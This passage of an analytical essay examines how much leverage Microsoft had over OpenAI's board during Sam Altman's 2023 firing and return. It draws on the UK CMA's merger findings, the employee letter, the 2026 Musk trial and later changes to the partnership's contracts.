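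These rights almost certainly did not cover the choice of chief executive. The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined the contract in force in November 2023. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the contract left OpenAI's strategy, management and daily operations to a company wholly owned by the charity. Investors could vote only on matters related to "typical financial investor protections". The CMA redacted one of Microsoft's rights from the published text, so a small doubt remains. But Nadella probably would not have needed his three plans if he could have vetoed the firing.

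The CMA found that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board, but Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreements left it out. A Microsoft director probably would not have prevented Altman's firing, because the four directors who fired him would still have been a majority on a board of seven, and the bylaws let them act by written consent without telling the others first.

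### Where its leverage came from

Money was Microsoft's slowest source of pressure. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and could have tried to delay any payment still due, within the limits of its contract. The CMA's published text does not show how much OpenAI had received by November 2023. Even if OpenAI had received the whole sum, the directors would soon have needed more, and OpenAI's investors were already pressing for Altman's return. The CMA found cases in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, but the CMA redacted the details.

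OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing was more immediate. OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and the CMA concluded that this gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". There is no evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut OpenAI off during the crisis. Doing so would have broken Microsoft's own AI products, just as Nadella was assuring customers that they would keep working. A subtler and more plausible threat was that OpenAI would get fewer new chips. It was short of chips and relied on Microsoft for more, and an Altman lab inside Microsoft would have competed for the same machines.

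Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology made hiring the staff a more serious threat. Researchers who leave a lab normally lose access to its models. Microsoft already had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, so a team that moved there could probably have continued much of its existing work. But the contract restricted how Microsoft could use the technology, and the licence excluded artificial general intelligence.

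That exclusion gave OpenAI's directors some contractual power over Microsoft. If they declared that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, Microsoft would lose access to the lab's future models. But they could not credibly have made that declaration in November 2023 to win a dispute over who should be chief executive.

Microsoft's ability to hire OpenAI's staff put pressure on the board fastest. The directors might have found another investor in a few months, but they could not have replaced some 700 people in a week. Only Microsoft could offer all of those people jobs under Altman, along with the computers and much of the technology they already used.

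### Was Microsoft decisive?

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 because of Microsoft's possible role in Altman's return. With access to internal documents from both companies, it concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events. After the firing, Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors and dealt mostly with Altman and other senior people at OpenAI. The CMA thought Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's active support, but it also gave weight to the employee letter, which OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised.

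The staff's loyalty did not depend on Microsoft. Senior researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had announced any jobs. Altman and Brockman could have started a company, as Nadella feared, and would have had little trouble raising money. But a new company would have needed time to obtain chips and would have had no right to OpenAI's models, while Microsoft already had both.

Employees stood to make a lot of money from the pending share sale, but only if OpenAI remained valuable. That gave them a reason to demand Altman's return whatever Microsoft did. It also gave them a reason not to carry out their threat to leave, since leaving would have destroyed much of that value. The sale is therefore a better explanation of why so many people signed the letter than of why the directors believed them.

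The directors chose to give the staff only one vague sentence of explanation, although they had Sutskever's 52-page memo and their own complaints about Altman. A fuller explanation could have persuaded some employees to wait for Shear's investigation, though it would not have won everyone over and might have exposed the people who had supplied the evidence. Instead, people who already trusted Altman heard nothing specific against him, and by Monday nearly all of them had signed the employees' letter.

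Microsoft's help was probably necessary to reverse Altman's firing so quickly, but it would not have been enough without the staff's support. If only Altman, Brockman and a few researchers had gone to Microsoft, OpenAI would have suffered a serious loss but could have carried on under Shear, with whom Nadella had publicly said he was ready to work. Because nearly everyone threatened to leave, the directors risked having little left to govern. It is harder to judge what would have happened without Microsoft. The staff might still have won, but more slowly, and the directors would have had time to explain themselves or split the opposition.

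The CMA found that Altman had consulted Microsoft about the new board, but that Microsoft's role "was not decisive". It redacted its reason for this finding. The text messages released in 2026 partly support the finding, because Summers became a director despite Smith's objection. Scott objected to Greene, who did not join, but nobody has shown that his objection was the reason.

### What the CMA's decision settled

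The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of "material influence" over OpenAI but not "de facto control". Under UK merger law, a company has material influence over another if it can affect the other's policy, for example by vetoing proposals, and de facto control if it can determine that policy.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but OpenAI at first denied this. In September 2024, OpenAI instead told the CMA about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs", which the published text does not name, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. By then OpenAI was planning its restructuring and needed Microsoft's cooperation, so it had a motive to stress its dependence. The CMA's own reading of internal documents nevertheless supports much of OpenAI's later account.

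The decision is good evidence about November 2023, but the CMA was answering a narrower legal question, whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI's commercial policy in March 2025. The CMA relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing, so it could easily have found the question harder to decide in November 2023. It also could not act on the influence Microsoft had acquired in 2019, because too much time had passed.

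Some critics suspected political pressure. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the regulator. The decision came only a day after the formal launch of the merger inquiry, but that launch followed 15 months of work, and the CMA had invited comments on the partnership in December 2023 (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). Political pressure could have affected how the CMA applied a test with no clear boundary, but it is a less likely explanation for the CMA's specific findings about who spoke to whom during the crisis.

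### The governance argument

The crisis suggests that, at any AI lab with a structure like OpenAI's, the board's power to fire the chief executive depends on other people accepting its decision. The board can lawfully dismiss the chief executive, but the lab cannot function without staff, capital and computing. Anyone who can supply these to a rival, or move them there, can therefore make the dismissal unworkable.

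Few people would dispute the directors' legal power, and Nadella objected to how they used it. The claim about what a lab needs is also hard to deny, but it matters only if the board has to keep the lab running. Toner thought that OpenAI's mission might in some circumstances justify destroying the company. A director who believes that has less reason to fear a mass resignation. But if OpenAI had collapsed in November 2023, its staff would probably have continued similar work at Microsoft, where no charity could overrule the shareholders. The directors would have lost their influence over that work without stopping it.

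Microsoft's capital and computing did not defeat the directors by themselves. Microsoft had both on the Friday, but the directors held out all weekend and settled after the employees threatened to move to Microsoft. A supplier with the same resources would have had much less power over a lab whose staff were divided or trusted the board more than the chief executive.

Nadella blamed the directors instead. In court he called their handling of the firing "amateur city", GeekWire reports. He also pointed out that the new board could have ignored his suggestions. His criticism of the directors' competence has some merit. They gave Murati less than a day to prepare, replaced her two days later and never made a public case against Altman. A better-prepared board might have survived. But the board's freedom to refuse was mostly formal, because the directors risked losing the staff if they used their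 legal right to turn down Altman and every candidate Microsoft liked.

It matters who has this kind of leverage. Nadella told the court that he suggested nobody with a safety background because he did not think safety was the problem. The head of a company with billions of dollars at stake could reasonably put stability first. OpenAI's charity had a different purpose, and its directors were supposed to decide for themselves whether safety was a problem.

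The former directors reply that they were doing their job. They argue that a board cannot supervise a chief executive if it cannot trust what he tells it, so removing him is an ordinary use of its authority, even if investors and employees object. Toner and McCauley went further in a May 2024 essay for The Economist, whose headline said that AI firms "mustn't govern themselves". They were defending their own conduct, but their reply is compatible with the governance argument. The directors may have been right to fire Altman but lacked the power to keep him out. If so, better directors would not be enough, and somebody outside the company would have to share the supervision.

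Musk's lawyers made the strongest claim, arguing that Microsoft's approval rights gave it effective control and that the text messages about new directors showed its influence over the nonprofit board. According to GeekWire, Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected an approval request. That could mean that Microsoft left OpenAI alone, or that OpenAI asked only for things it knew Microsoft would accept. The CMA's evidence on commercial deals, which were covered by different terms, is mixed. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But that August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

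The lawyers' argument fits OpenAI's 2025 restructuring better than Altman's return. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a more conventional one, and a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on this happening by the end of the year. Wetter confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft's approval rights covered the change. Microsoft could therefore have blocked both the restructuring and the investment, whereas it had no veto over Altman's dismissal. Even in 2025, though, it could not impose a structure of its own.

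### Why the trial did not answer the question

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. It deliberated for two hours, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. The verdict form, reproduced by The Decoder (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. Molo correctly told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The claim against Microsoft was that it had helped OpenAI commit that breach, so the jury did not decide that claim either. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Microsoft welcomed the decision.

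A verdict on the merits might not have settled much about November 2023 either. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed a charity for profit, and Altman's return was only one piece of evidence in it. The trial contributed to the question of control mainly by making the exhibits and testimony public.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

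### How Microsoft's leverage has changed

In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to appoint a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the right in July 2024. An observer might have noticed signs of trouble before another dismissal, but directors could also have acted by written consent without telling the observer.

OpenAI has since found other sources of money and computing. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, a chance to provide it before OpenAI turned to anyone else. It lost that right too in the restructuring of October 2025, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.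 Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon.

Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring had ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights, but some exclusivity remained. OpenAI became free to offer its products on any cloud only under a later contract, which the companies announced as the trial began in spring 2026. That contract also made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which the restructuring had secured through 2032, non-exclusive. The restructuring had already moved the power to declare artificial general intelligence from OpenAI's board to an independent panel, and the new contract removed the clause under which such a declaration could cut Microsoft off from later models. OpenAI's directors have thus lost one of their few contractual powers over Microsoft, though the lab now depends less on the company.

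The restructuring also gave Microsoft ordinary shares. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, counting all shares that investors and employees could claim. Employees and other investors had 47%, according to Neowin, which leaves about 26% for the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Press reports in 2026 still gave Microsoft's stake as 27%, though any shares OpenAI has issued since the restructuring would have reduced it. The charity has formal control of the new company, OpenAI Group, whatever the size of its stake, because it appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time.

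OpenAI still treats Microsoft as a source of risk. It warned investors that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). A spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total. A threat to withdraw computing would now put much more of Microsoft's own income at risk than in 2023, and OpenAI could turn to other suppliers.

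The employees' leverage does not depend on any of these contracts. If OpenAI's directors fired a popular chief executive today, the staff could still threaten to leave together, and more companies could now afford to hire them.
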